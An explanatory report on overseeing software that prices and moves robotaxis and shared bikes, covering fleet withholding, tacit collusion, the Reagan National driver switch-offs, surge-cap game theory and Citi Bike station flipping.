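# Oversight of AI-controlled assets that set their own prices and move themselves

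## How an asset can price and move itself

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers on request without a human driver. Software steers it, sets the price of each trip, and directs the car when it is empty. A company with hundreds of cars in a city sets prices and moves empty cars all day, too quickly for a person to approve each decision.

An *AI-controlled asset* is a vehicle, bike, battery or other machine for which software chooses the price and location without a human approving each decision. Robotaxis are a clear example. The *operator* is the company or program that controls a fleet of such assets. An *overseer* is a human or public body that can inspect, change or stop the system, such as a manager inside the company or a state regulator.

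*Dynamic pricing* means changing a price automatically as supply and demand change. A *surge fee* is the amount the operator adds to a fare when demand exceeds supply. *Rebalancing* means moving idle assets from where they are plentiful to where people want them. Pricing and rebalancing affect each other, because the fare affects how many people ride, their trips affect where the cars end up, and the cars' locations affect the next fare. An overseer who looks at only one can therefore easily misread it.

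### The control loop

Ride-hailing companies built systems to set fares and direct human drivers, and a robotaxi fleet needs much the same components. Qin, Zhu and Ye (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing*, describe such a system as a chain of modules. A pricing module quotes a fare, which the passenger accepts or rejects. A matching module then assigns a car to the request. After the trip, a repositioning module directs the idle car towards where new requests are likely.

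In a hypothetical example, a concert is ending at 10:00 p.m. The software that runs a fleet of cars divides the city into zones and forecasts that thirty people near the concert hall will want a car in the next five minutes at the ordinary fare of $12. That zone has ten idle cars. A residential zone five minutes' drive away has thirty idle cars and ten expected requests.

Next the software sets fares. Suppose that near the hall every extra dollar turns away two riders, so that the number who accept a fare of *p* dollars is 30 − 2(*p* − 12). Ten cars can serve ten riders, and the formula gives ten riders at $22, so the software charges $22 there, including a $10 surge fee. In the residential zone the fare stays at $12. Ten people near the hall accept the quote, and the other twenty walk to the train. Meanwhile the software sends the twenty spare cars in the residential zone to the hall empty.

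At 10:05 those cars arrive, and the software counts cars and requests again. Thirty more people have come out, as keen to get home as the first thirty, but twenty cars are now waiting, so the same formula gives $17. The fare has dropped by $5 only because cars moved. The residential zone now has no spare cars, and an eleventh request there would raise its fare.

Qin and colleagues note that one program could in theory handle both matching and repositioning, by treating an empty drive as a trip with an imaginary passenger. But most platforms run the two separately, at different intervals and with different measures of success, so there may be no single goal for an overseer to inspect. Simple rules that choose the best immediate return tend to be short-sighted, so much of the research uses *reinforcement learning*, which trains software by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, such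 as profit. Software trained on long-run reward can look faulty to someone on the pavement, because it may leave a paying passenger waiting when a car will be worth more elsewhere in twenty minutes.

*Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (Dai, Wu and Zhang, 2025) describes a central planner for a fleet of electric robo-taxis. At every time step, the planner tracks each car's destination, time to arrival and battery charge on arrival, along with the waiting requests and free chargers. It gives each car one of four orders: take a trip, reposition, charge, or carry on as before. The number of possible combinations grows rapidly with the size of the fleet, so the algorithm assigns cars one at a time and updates its record after each assignment. In a simulation of 300 cars based on New York trip records, it earned 91% of a theoretical upper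 bound. A simpler rule, which picks the car with the fullest battery among those nearest, earned 71%.

The simulation covers only movement, though. Its average demand varies with the route and time of day, but not with the fare. Qin and colleagues list the joint control of pricing and other decisions as an unsolved problem.

### Persuading drivers, instructing cars

When drivers are human, a fare turns some riders away and, because a driver's pay is roughly proportional to it, also attracts drivers. Drivers can usually choose whether to reposition, so platforms often pay them a bonus to do so. A driver can still ignore the bonus, refuse the trip or go home. Those who do respond take time to arrive. *Feedback delay* is the time between a price change and the arrival of the assets that respond to it.

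An autonomous car goes where the dispatch software sends it. The car still needs time to cross town, but the operator doesn't have to persuade a driver to make the trip, so there is no longer a fixed link between fare and supply. The operator can move twenty cars without changing the fare. Raising the fare brings more robotaxis to an area only if the dispatch software counts expected fares when it chooses where to send them.

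Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi market, tells riders that prices may rise at busy times to help it manage requests and keep rides available. A platform with human drivers can also justify surge fees by saying that the extra money brings more drivers onto the road. That argument mostly doesn't apply to a robotaxi fleet of fixed size, though the operator might free up a few cars by cutting short some charging or maintenance. For such a fleet, the surge fee works mainly by leading some riders to go elsewhere.

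Robotaxis that follow the operator's instructions also eliminate the ways drivers could game the operator, such as logging off together to create a shortage or turning down short trips while they wait for a better one. Customers can still walk one street over into a cheaper zone, or request and cancel rides to see how the fare reacts. A rival can still book cars it does not want in order to empty a district, and the operator can create a shortage itself. If the cars run as separate agents, each maximising its own reward, they may also have incentives similar to the drivers'.

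### Who controls the cars

How far these incentives extend depends on who controls the cars. In a variation on the concert hall example, all thirty cars are already there for thirty riders.

If one operator controls every car, it can carry everyone at $12 and take in $360. If it holds one car back, it can charge 29 riders $12.50 each and take in $362.50. Its best option is to park three cars and charge $13.50, which brings in $364.50 and saves the cost of three trips. Keeping available assets out of the market to raise the price is called *withholding*. The gain is small here because these riders readily drop out as the price rises, but it grows when riders have no alternative. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, raises this concern, arguing that economies of scale and network effects may leave the market highly concentrated. According to the article, Uber and Lyft cannot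 raise fares too far today because many travellers can still take a taxi, a bus or their own car. If robotaxis drive out those alternatives, this limit on fares will weaken.

If the thirty cars are split between two rival operators, each earns $180 by running all fifteen of its cars. If only one operator parks a car, it earns $175, because the rival collects most of the benefit. If both park one, the fare goes to $13 and each earns $182. Either could then earn $187.50 by putting its parked car back on the road while the other's stays parked. So competition protects riders in a single round. It is much less obvious that it does so over thousands of rounds, when each operator's software adjusts to what the other did last time.

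In the third arrangement, each asset acts for itself. A lone car that stays out of the market gives up $12 and gains nothing, so it has no reason to withhold. But the cars may coordinate poorly. If thirty cars each react to a $22 fare, they may all drive to the hall when ten would be enough. Dai and colleagues make the general point that software that treats cars as independent decision-makers falls short of the theoretical best result because it doesn't account for the combined effect of the cars' moves. Even a company that owns all its cars can run them this way to save computation. Cars that own themselves, which some people have proposed, would be the extreme case.

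### Gaming, unstable feedback and unintended equilibria

*Gaming* means triggering a rule in the software, such as one that raises fares or pays a bonus, without supplying what the rule is meant to pay for. A shortage or demand that someone has manufactured may then look real in the operator's data.

*Unstable feedback* can occur even when no one is cheating. Suppose that at 10:05 the software forecasts another thirty concertgoers and sends fifteen more cars to the hall. By 10:10 the crowd has gone, and the cars are waiting outside a closed building while fares rise in the zones they left. The software then sends them back, perhaps too late again. Each order was reasonable given the data at the time, but the system overshoots because conditions change about as fast as the cars can travel.

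An *equilibrium* is a state in which no participant gains by changing its own behaviour alone. An *unintended equilibrium* is one that nobody chose and that leaves riders, or everybody, worse off than they could be. The two rivals at the concert hall could end up in one. If they meet only once, keeping one car each parked is not stable, because either rival gains by putting its car back in service. If they meet every night, and each expects the other to respond to extra cars by adding its own, each may do best to keep its car parked as long as the other does. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message between them.

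An overseer would probably notice unstable feedback soonest, because fares swing and empty cars move back and forth. In a bad equilibrium, fares are steady and the cars are where the software is trying to put them, so no one could tell from a day's records that the outcome was bad without working out what a better one would have been.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of that year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes by city, but Bloomberg estimated that in September, when the service covered 13 metropolitan areas, it had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin and 200 in Atlanta, with smaller fleets elsewhere (cited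 in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Fleets of this size are already large enough for the concert hall calculation to matter in a busy district.

In most of these cities, riders book through Waymo's own app and Waymo sets the fare. In Austin and Atlanta, riders can get a Waymo only through Uber, which also sets the fare. When the companies announced the deal, Lung (2024) reported in *Uber and Waymo expand driverless ride service in two new major metros* that Uber would "exclusively manage and dispatch" the cars. According to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026), a rider who requests an UberX and is offered a Waymo pays the same price whether they accept it or decline and get a human driver. Uber's *How is the price of a trip determined?* mentions that a fare may include a dynamic pricing charge.

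In those two cities, one company's software drives the car and another's prices the trip. The same fare applies to robotaxis and human drivers. It has to be high enough to attract the drivers, but the robotaxis come regardless. Uber lists the number of autonomous vehicles as a factor in drivers' earnings. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Atlanta's drivers' union blames Waymo for lower pay and longer waits between rides, though the union has collected no hard data.

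*Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reports that the arrangement will end in January 2028, when Waymo plans to launch its own app in both cities and Uber will be free to bring in other robotaxi companies there. Austin and Atlanta will then be closer to the case of rival operators, each with its own prices and dispatch. *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Uber had already stopped offering Waymo rides in that city by the end of June 2026.

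Nearly all individual pricing and dispatch decisions must be automatic. Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, according to the regulator's figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is one ride every 1.7 seconds on average, too fast for staff to approve each fare and assignment. People presumably still choose the minimum fare, the limits and the goals that the software pursues. Automatic pricing also need not involve surge fees. *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (Axios, 2026) summarises a comparison of San Francisco fares from the turn of 2025–26 that found no demand-based surges at Tesla, whose much smaller fleet still carried safety monitors.

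Waymo's *Trip pricing* lists the factors in a fare: a minimum price, distance, time, the level of demand at the time of the request, and the "demand and availability" around the pickup and dropoff points. The last factor confirms that the position of the cars affects the fare. *Trip pricing* does not give riders the formula, the weights, a cap on increases, the zone boundaries or how often the fare changes.

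Dispatch is even less clear. On the Uber app, Waymo gives priority to requests close to an available car. In its own app, Waymo (2026) introduced prioritised matching in June for members who pay for its Premier programme, so matching depends on the rider's membership as well as the car's location. Neither company's pages for riders explain how the software positions idle cars or, in Austin and Atlanta, whose software does so. The pages also don't disclose whether pricing and repositioning serve one goal or several, or whether either uses reinforcement learning.

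These choices cover a lot of driving. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% a quarter earlier. Hubbard suggests several possible reasons, including that the fleet grew faster than demand and that cars were being positioned for new territory, but could not tell from the published data which was right.

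## Drivers who switched off their apps to raise airport fares

Published data rarely show why a car is idle, but in May 2019 drivers at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, D.C., explained their reason to a local television station. According to a summary of WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, 120 to 150 Uber and Lyft drivers would gather in the airport's waiting lot, sometimes for hours, before the evening rush. Several times a night they switched off their apps together for a minute or two. The pricing software then counted no available drivers, although the cars were still in the lot, and raised the fare. The drivers then switched their apps back on to collect the higher fare.

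*Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019) quotes a driver who said the group knew when planes would land and switched off their apps five minutes beforehand. Surges reached "$10, $12, sometimes $19". The drivers said their pay no longer covered their expenses. Drive United, an informal drivers' union, did not deny the practice and said it "should surprise no one". Lyft warned that it could remove drivers for fraudulent behaviour. Uber said the behaviour was "neither widespread or permissible" and that it had technical safeguards against it. Salon (2019) reported in June that drivers from across the country had since come forward with similar stories.

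Uber had used almost the same sentence two years earlier, about an academic study. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) uses interviews and forum data to examine how Uber drivers cope when software manages them. The University of Warwick's announcement mentions interviews in New York and London and 1,012 posts from the forum UberPeople.net. In one exchange a driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." Another warned that Uber would find out, and the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week. IBTimes UK's *Uber conspiracy* reported that Uber called many of the comments behind the research "untrue".

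The forum posts are good evidence that drivers tried to organise switch-offs, but much weaker evidence that enough drivers joined in or that fares rose as a result. Zalmanson told Youn and Theodorou only that the team had found "some incidents" in which drivers attempted to coordinate. The later *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms* (Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2021) added interviews with Uber executives and engineers, but was still mainly about drivers' perceptions. Neither study measured how common the practice was, so they cannot settle the dispute with Uber.

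Some sceptics doubted that the tactic could work. The blog post *Your Private Driver* argued that drivers coming online would eliminate the surge, so those who had waited for it had wasted their time. Avedian (2019), writing as an Uber driver in *Can Uber drivers really manipulate surge pricing as reported in the media?*, thought the scheme would take massive coordination and could work at most in places such as an airport with a very small queue. Avedian also noted that the television station had found no evidence of it at the region's other two major airports, Dulles and Baltimore-Washington, apparently in part because drivers there had no central lot to wait in. This lends some support to the Reagan National story, since drivers would need a shared lot to act together and notice who had not joined in.

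### A game with two drivers

The sceptics' objection turns on what a driver gains by staying online while others switch off. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, worked this out with a game that reduces the airport lot to two drivers. Each driver either stays online or switches off, waits for the fare to rise and then comes back. *D* is the average number of riders who want a car, between one and two, and *S* is the number of drivers whose apps are on. If *S* is at least as large as *D*, riders pay only the base cost. Otherwise:

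fare = base cost + maximum surge × (*D* − *S*) / *D*

The maximum surge is the fee when no drivers are online. The game assumes that a driver who comes back online can accept a rider at the higher fare before the software lowers it again.

Suppose that the base cost is $10, that riders accept any fare, and that *D* is 1.5, so that one rider turns up half the time and two turn up the other half. If both drivers stay online, the fare is $10 and each has a three-in-four chance of getting a rider, so each earns $7.50 on average. If one switches off, the fare rises by a third of the maximum surge. The driver who stayed online is then certain to get a rider, while the other comes back late and gets one only half the time. If both switch off, the fare rises by the full maximum surge, and each again has a three-in-four chance of getting a rider when they return.

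Average earnings per driver therefore depend on the maximum surge as follows:

| What the driver does | Maximum surge $4 | Maximum surge $10 | Maximum surge $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays online, as does the other | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Stays online while the other is off | $11.33 | $13.33 | $16.67 |
| Switches off while the other is online | $5.67 | $6.67 | $8.33 |
| Switches off, as does the other | $10.50 | $15.00 | $22.50 |

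A maximum surge of $4 puts the drivers in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. If the other driver is online, staying online earns $7.50 and switching off earns $5.67. If the other is off, staying online earns $11.33 and switching off earns $10.50. Both therefore stay online and earn $7.50 each, although they would earn $10.50 each if both switched off. Riders pay the base cost because the drivers can't rely on each other to switch off.

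At $10 the game becomes a *stag hunt*, in which cooperation pays only if the other player cooperates too. A driver who expects the other to switch off can expect to earn $15 by doing the same and $13.33 by staying online. A driver who expects the other to stay online can expect $7.50 by staying online too and $6.67 by switching off. Both online and both off are equilibria, and which one the drivers settle into depends on trust. Switching off pays more on average if a driver thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will do it. People who wait side by side for hours could easily be that confident.

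When the maximum surge is $20, a driver doesn't need to trust the other driver to switch off too. Switching off earns $8.33 rather than $7.50 if the other stays online, and $22.50 rather than $16.67 if the other is off. The type of game changes at maximum surges of $6 and $15. Switching off is also safer when there are more riders. If two riders are waiting for two drivers and will pay any fare, the driver who comes back late still finds a rider, so switching off pays however small the surge.

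These results are for a single round. The drivers at Reagan National faced many of the same people repeatedly, like the rival operators who meet every night at the concert hall, so they may have cooperated even in a prisoner's dilemma. They also coordinated by talking, unlike pricing algorithms that collude tacitly.

The objection in *Your Private Driver* is still partly valid, because the two-driver game depends on the software reacting slowly when drivers return. Schröder and colleagues dropped that assumption in a simulation of 160 drivers at one airport, where the fare falls as soon as drivers come back online. No driver can then profit from their own switch-off, because the gain goes to whoever is online at that moment.

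The drivers still earn more as a group when some of them switch off. With everyone online, fares are $16, drivers wait an average of 50 minutes between half-hour round trips, and each earns $12 an hour. The group earns most when 91 of the 160 drivers are offline at any time. The fare is then $27.14, those online wait about 19 minutes, and average earnings are $14.39 an hour, including the offline drivers, who earn nothing. So the sceptics are right about the individual driver, but the tactic can work if drivers take turns going offline.

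In the simulation, drivers take turns. Each driver stays offline for at most 20 minutes and joins only one surge per ride, and the fare repeatedly jumps and falls back, much as in the records from Reagan National. Schröder and colleagues chose some of the settings so that surges would occur, and the 20-minute limit largely determines how long each one lasts. The resemblance therefore shows that drivers' choices alone could produce such a pattern, but it is not independent evidence that they did.

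### Looking for withholding in the fares

Outsiders usually cannot see how many drivers are online, so Schröder and colleagues looked in the fares for signs that drivers were withholding their service. Between 31 May and 25 June 2019 they recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. They requested a new estimate for each route every 2 to 30 seconds, over three to seven days per location.

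Reagan National had two kinds of surge. The long ones came during the morning and evening rush hours and have an innocent explanation, since slow traffic makes each trip longer and leaves fewer drivers free. The short ones came between about 7 p.m. and 3 a.m., when the roads were clear. They lasted around 20 minutes each and peaked at about $10.

Schröder and colleagues counted the seats on arriving planes to find out whether waves of passengers had caused the short surges. On the evening of 4 June, surges came every 30 to 40 minutes, but arrivals did not follow that pattern. The highest correlation between the two was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Uber Black, the company's premium service, had almost no surges at the airport that day, although a sudden crowd would probably have raised demand for it too. A change in the number of available drivers is the more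 likely cause, especially as drivers had already admitted to switching off their apps.

The landings and surges match the drivers' account only loosely in places. Half of the gaps between landings were two minutes or less, so "five minutes before" a landing could be almost any time in the evening, unless the drivers meant a cluster of flights. The surges also lasted much longer than the minute or two that drivers reportedly had their apps off. Seat counts are only a rough measure of how many people want an Uber.

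For the other locations, Schröder and colleagues had little besides the fares, so they used the speed of price changes to separate the base cost from the surge fee. The base cost depends on the trip's length and expected duration, so it drifts over hours as traffic builds up and clears, while the surge fee can jump within minutes. To compare short and long routes, they divided each fare by the base cost at the time, then calculated how much the result changed from one minute to the next. They set aside the minutes with no change and fitted two bell curves centred on zero to the rest. The narrow curve represents rounding errors and slow changes in base cost, and the wide one represents surges.

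In their examples, the typical change was about 0.3% of the base cost for the narrow curve and 5% for the wide one. On a $16 base cost, that is 5 cents a minute against 80 cents. The width of the wide curve measures the strength of a route's surges, and the share of changes that belong to it measures their frequency. Brussels and Johannesburg had no significant surges, and San Francisco's airport had strong but infrequent ones. Surges were strong and frequent at Reagan National and on routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai.

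The resemblance makes withholding in those cities more plausible, because drivers there faced similar incentives. But Schröder and colleagues write that their results "do not directly imply" that drivers induced all of these surges. The method detects price jumps, which demand can also cause. All twelve train station routes had fairly strong surges, which could come from a trainload of people requesting cars at once. The locations also did not fall into distinct groups, so any line between normal and suspicious is a matter of judgement. Los Angeles International Airport scored close to Reagan National, but when the researchers looked at its fares directly, they did not find the same strong, frequent surges. With only one confirmed case for comparison, nobody can calculate the method's false alarm rate. It is probably most useful for picking out places that someone with access to the supply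 records should investigate.

In 2019 only Uber could detect these patterns with something close to certainty, Zalmanson told Youn and Theodorou. Outsiders may find it even harder today. Consumer Reports had 174 volunteers price more than 40 Uber and Lyft routes, all checking the same trip at nearly the same moment, and found several different prices on every route. On the 30 routes that volunteers checked online, the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups was 42.4%. If fares now vary this much between riders, a researcher who tracks the quotes to one account could mistake an expired discount for a surge.

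### Why a cap on surge fees can backfire

Uber responded to the reports from Reagan National by capping the surge fee there. Schröder and colleagues collected their data after the reports and attribute the identical height of the evening surges to the cap. So the cap did not end the surges, but without fares from before it was introduced, it is impossible to tell whether it made them less frequent.

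In the two-driver example, both drivers always switch off when the surge can reach $20, but both stay online when it is capped at $4. However, Schröder and colleagues warn that a cap is "not an effective response" and may even have the opposite of its intended effect if demand is highly *elastic*, meaning that many riders drop out as the fare rises.

The two results are compatible because the example assumed that riders would pay anything. In that case, a large surge fee only rewards withholding, and a cap reduces the reward. If riders leave quickly, a large surge fee also makes withholding risky, because a driver who comes back late may find nobody waiting. A cap then reduces the reward but also removes much of the risk.

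Schröder and colleagues' formulas for elastic demand can produce a case of this kind. Suppose the base cost is still $10, two riders on average want a car at that price, and each extra dollar turns away 3% of them. The maximum surge is $20. If one driver switches off, the fare rises to $20 and an average of 1.4 riders remain. The online driver takes one, which leaves the driver who switched off with a 40% chance of a rider. That chance is worth $8 on average, less than the $10 from staying online. If both switch off, the fare is $30 and each earns $12 on average, but either could have earned $20 by staying online. So both stay online, and riders pay $10.

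Now a regulator cuts the maximum surge to $4. If one driver switches off alone, the fare rises to $12, which turns away just 6% of riders. That driver earns $10.56 on average instead of $10. If both switch off, each earns $12.32, slightly more than the $12 either would get by staying online. Both therefore switch off and riders pay $14, so the lower cap has raised the fare by $4.

Elastic demand makes the cap backfire only if there are also enough riders for a late driver to count on getting one. With 1.5 riders instead of two and the same sensitivity to price, both drivers stay online under either cap, because a driver who comes back late has too little chance of getting a rider.

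A cap on the surge can also leave the fare unchanged. If a large group of drivers coordinates, the fare that maximises its total earnings is $21.67, assuming a $10 base cost, the same 3% response and as many riders as drivers. With a maximum surge of $20, the group reaches that fare by keeping 58% of drivers offline. With a maximum of $15, it must keep 78% offline, but riders pay the same. The fare falls only if the maximum is below $11.67, because then even a complete switch-off cannot raise it to $21.67.

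To choose a cap, a regulator therefore needs information it may not have, including how readily riders leave the service and how well drivers coordinate. Schröder and colleagues suggest changing the conditions that make it profitable for drivers to switch off their apps. Shared rides reduce the number of cars riders need, and better public transport gives them an alternative when fares rise.

### When one operator owns both cars

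These drivers were all people with separate incomes. Schröder and colleagues mention autonomous fleets only in passing, so what follows is an inference from their formula, not one of their results.

Suppose one operator owns both cars in the first example, with 1.5 riders who will pay any fare and a maximum surge of $4. The operator earns $15 if both cars stay available, $17 if it makes one unavailable until the fare rises, and $21 if it does this with both. Two independent drivers stayed online in this situation because each feared losing a rider to the other. An operator that owns both cars earns the same fare whichever one gets the rider, so it doesn't face this dilemma. Withholding cars is profitable for it at any surge fee above zero. It also doesn't need a shared lot or a promise from anyone, and it has no drivers who could reveal the arrangement to a television reporter.

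Riders who leave when the fare rises give a single owner some reason not to hold back cars, but less than they gave the drivers. In the elastic example with a $20 maximum surge, the two drivers stayed online and earned $20 between them. A single owner would hold back one car, let the fare rise to $20 and take in $28. If a regulator then cut the maximum surge to $4, the owner would hold back both cars, and the fare would fall to $14. The same cut raised the fare from $10 to $14 when the two drivers were independent. The warning that a lower cap can raise fares may therefore not apply to a robotaxi fleet under one owner.

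Faking scarcity is only worthwhile if someone else's formula sets the fare. An operator that sets its own fares could charge these riders the same $14 and leave both cars available. It might still park a few cars, as in the concert hall example, but it wouldn't need to do so to raise the fare. An overseer who looked only for cars that go offline just before a surge would catch an operator that fakes scarcity but miss one that charges the higher fare directly.

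Some robotaxis operate under another company's pricing formula, as Waymo's do under Uber's in Austin and Atlanta. If Waymo decides when a car leaves service to charge or be cleaned, it has some influence over how many cars Uber's software counts as available. There is no evidence that Waymo has used this to raise fares, and it has less room to do so because Uber controls dispatch. A city law that allowed surge fees only during a shortage would also give an operator that otherwise set its own prices a reason to create one.

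The same problem could arise outside transport. Schröder and colleagues point to proposals for automatic pricing in electricity grids, where much of the demand follows fixed daily routines and barely responds to price. A company that controlled many batteries on such a grid could be in the same position as the owner of both cars.

Detection would also be harder than it was at the airport. Uber could see which drivers had switched off their apps together, and it had a reason to act because they were manipulating its pricing formula. With a robotaxi fleet, the company that holds the availability records may also profit from the shortage. An outsider would need to know when and why each car became unavailable to tell a false shortage from one caused by many cars charging at once, and operators may not disclose that information unless reporting rules require it.

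## Riders who farmed Citi Bike's relocation rewards

A few users of Citi Bike, New York's bike-sharing service, created shortages by moving bikes, then collected rewards for ending them. These shortages were real, unlike the one at Reagan National, which existed only in Uber's data because the drivers' cars never left the lot. The rewards came from Bike Angels, a program that pays riders to move bikes from full stations to empty ones. Software sets the reward for each move, but people decide whether to move the bikes, so a Citi Bike is only partly an AI-controlled asset.

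A Citi Bike rider needs a bike where the trip starts and a free dock where it ends. Morning commuters empty the stations in residential areas and fill those near offices, then do the reverse in the evening. The operator uses trucks and vans to move bikes back, which is slow and expensive. In 2015 researchers at Cornell University suggested that Motivate, the operator Lyft bought in 2018, could also reward riders for trips that moved bikes to where they were needed. Daniel Freund, one of the researchers, told The Cornell Daily Sun (2018) that a tiny pilot began in October 2015.

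### How the software values a move

*Analytics and Bikes* (2019), the designers' own account, describes how the software scores each station by estimating, from the number of bikes there now, how many people will find no bike or no free dock over the coming hours. One more bike changes that estimate by at most one person in either direction. A bike returned to an office district at 8 a.m. may fill a dock that the next commuter needs, but at 4 p.m. it may be one that someone needs to get home.

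The first version of the program gave each station a fixed label for the whole rush hour, rather than using the score in real time, so that riders could plan ahead. When the designers checked the rewarded trips against the score, most had helped, but a substantial minority had made no difference or had made the balance worse. Motivate switched to real-time rewards in the summer of 2017. According to Cornell University, the software then re-evaluated the stations every 30 minutes, and Motivate later cut the interval to 15. In Scientific American's *How Bike Sharing Can Be More Efficient*, Freund put the gain from real-time information at around 15%.

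The designers chose the update interval by testing it on trips from the fixed-label version. Updates every 15 minutes were frequent enough to reward exactly the right trips, and hourly updates kept more than 97.5% of the benefit. But because the labels were fixed, riders in that data could not change a reward by moving bikes. The test could show how quickly ordinary demand made rewards outdated, but not what riders would do once their own trips affected them.

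Motivate estimated that the Bike Angels program did roughly 30% of the rebalancing in New York, according to MIT Sloan's *Innovating for a smoother ride* (2019). *Analytics and Bikes* credits the program with improving service as much as the trucks and vans did, and estimates that doing the same work by vehicle would cost over $1 million a year. The 30% estimate may differ from the claim of equal improvement because the first counts moves and the second counts riders who find a bike or dock. Both claims come from people with a stake in the program, and both are old. The NYC Comptroller's *Riding Forward* (2023) found that staff made over 100 rebalancing moves per bike a year from 2014 to 2019 but only 26 in 2022, so the riders' share may be very different now.

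### Twenty bikes, one block

*The Hustlers Who Make $6,000 a Month by Gaming Citi Bikes* (Maag, 2024), a New York Times report, describes how *station flipping* worked. A rider earned up to four points for taking a bike from a full station and up to four for docking it at an empty one. Anyone who moved at least four bikes in 24 hours earned triple points. A ride could therefore earn at most 24 points, worth $4.80 at 20 cents a point.

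At 10:00 a.m. on a Tuesday in August 2024, seven riders met at the station on Broadway and 53rd Street. Each rode a bike one block to Seventh Avenue, docked it, ran back and took another. By 10:14 the Broadway station was empty and the one on Seventh Avenue was full. At 10:15 the software recalculated the rewards and offered $4.80 for every bike brought back to Broadway, so the riders reversed direction.

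Moving twenty bikes back at that rate earns at most $96. The stations are then as they were at 10:00, and riders who wanted a bike or a dock are no better off than if the crew had done nothing. If the return trips leave Broadway full and Seventh Avenue empty, the next update can offer the maximum reward for rides in the other direction. A crew of seven that earned $96 in every 15-minute window would make $384 an hour, or about $55 each. This is an upper limit, because it requires one full station, one empty station and the top reward on every ride.

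Two features of the design made the trick more profitable. The rewards stayed fixed between updates, so riders earned as much for the twentieth bike they brought to an empty station as for the first, although the first helped far more. The designers had also scored each station in isolation to keep the calculation manageable, so an empty station could be rated as urgent even when most riders could walk to a full one a block away.

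Estimates of the flippers' earnings vary widely. Maag's estimate of $6,000 a month assumes ideal conditions and a lot of work. Mark Epperson, an actor who took part, told FOX 5 NY in *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big* that he made $1,000 to $2,000 a month over the summer, and that some others made $7,000 to $8,000. The rider at the top of the leaderboard collected 19,394 points, worth nearly $3,900, in the first 18 days of September. Even at 24 points a ride, that total takes about 45 rides a day. Maag's report does not link this rider to flipping, however, and high earnings alone do not prove it.

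Lyft told Maag that fewer than 10 of its tens of thousands of Bike Angels had flipped stations. That number seems low because Maag saw seven at one station in one morning, but the practice was probably rare. Other riders complained online that it was "super frustrating" to find a station artificially empty or full. No one appears to have measured how many people were affected. The harm to each person was probably small, because the missing bikes or docks were a block away.

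A wider shortage of open docks costs riders much more. In July 2026, when nearly every dock in Lower Manhattan was full, a commuter told Streetsblog NYC (2026) about a 30-minute search at 41 cents a minute, which comes to about $12. Lyft blamed a rainstorm. Flipping mainly hurt Lyft, which paid for rebalancing it did not get. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher who studies the ethics of algorithms, told Maag that Bike Angels do essential work for Lyft without employee benefits, and that he was pleased to see a few take back some control.

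### Lyft's warnings and new rules

Several riders told Maag that Lyft had tolerated flipping since before the pandemic. In late August 2024, Lyft emailed the people it suspected of flipping and threatened to remove them from the program. A few days later, six of the Broadway riders were taking bikes to various other places instead. Epperson told FOX 5 NY that flipping was "not happening anymore".

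The effect did not last. One Wednesday in September, 77 bikes stood at the Broadway station at 10:00 a.m., and 22 had gone by 10:04. Another 31 appeared on Seventh Avenue, and dozens of docks switched between full and empty for the next three hours. The independent online map that recorded this does not identify riders, but a commuter rush is very unlikely to have moved bikes back and forth like that.

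Lyft's *Bike Angels Terms & Conditions* (2024), updated that November, now forbid riders to move bikes in a way that raises the available rewards. They also forbid "chained" rides, in which each ride starts where the last one ended, if the chain earns more than a single ride with the same net effect. Lyft can cap earnings, take back points and close accounts. It has not said publicly whether the new rules ended flipping. It does not seem to have changed how often rewards update, since Citi Bike's help page, *Bike Angels Rewards Program*, still lists an interval of 15 minutes.

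Schneier (2024), in *Hacking the "Bike Angels" System for Moving Bikeshares*, also favoured detecting and banning the culprits, and thought catching most of them would be good enough. One reader suggested updating the rewards at random times, which would make it harder for a crew to plan its reversal. Another proposed charging more for trips that leave a nearly empty station or end at a nearly full one. Of these proposals, only the extra charge addressed why riders could profit from a loop.

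### Why the loop paid

Bike Angels awards points for trips that improve the distribution of bikes but does not deduct points for trips that worsen it. According to Citi Bike's help page, a trip from a station that needs bikes, or to one that needs free docks, simply earns no points. The crew therefore lost nothing by emptying the Broadway station and collected the full reward for refilling it.

Suppose instead that the software gives the whole system one score, which falls as the expected number of frustrated riders rises. Each move then earns or costs the rider the change in that score:

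payment = score after the move − score before the move

If three moves take the system from state A to B, then to C and back to A, the payments, each the change in score, add up to (B − A) + (C − B) + (A − C) = 0, because every score is added once and subtracted once. The same is true for a loop of any length and any number of people, so a crew that puts everything back where it was earns nothing.

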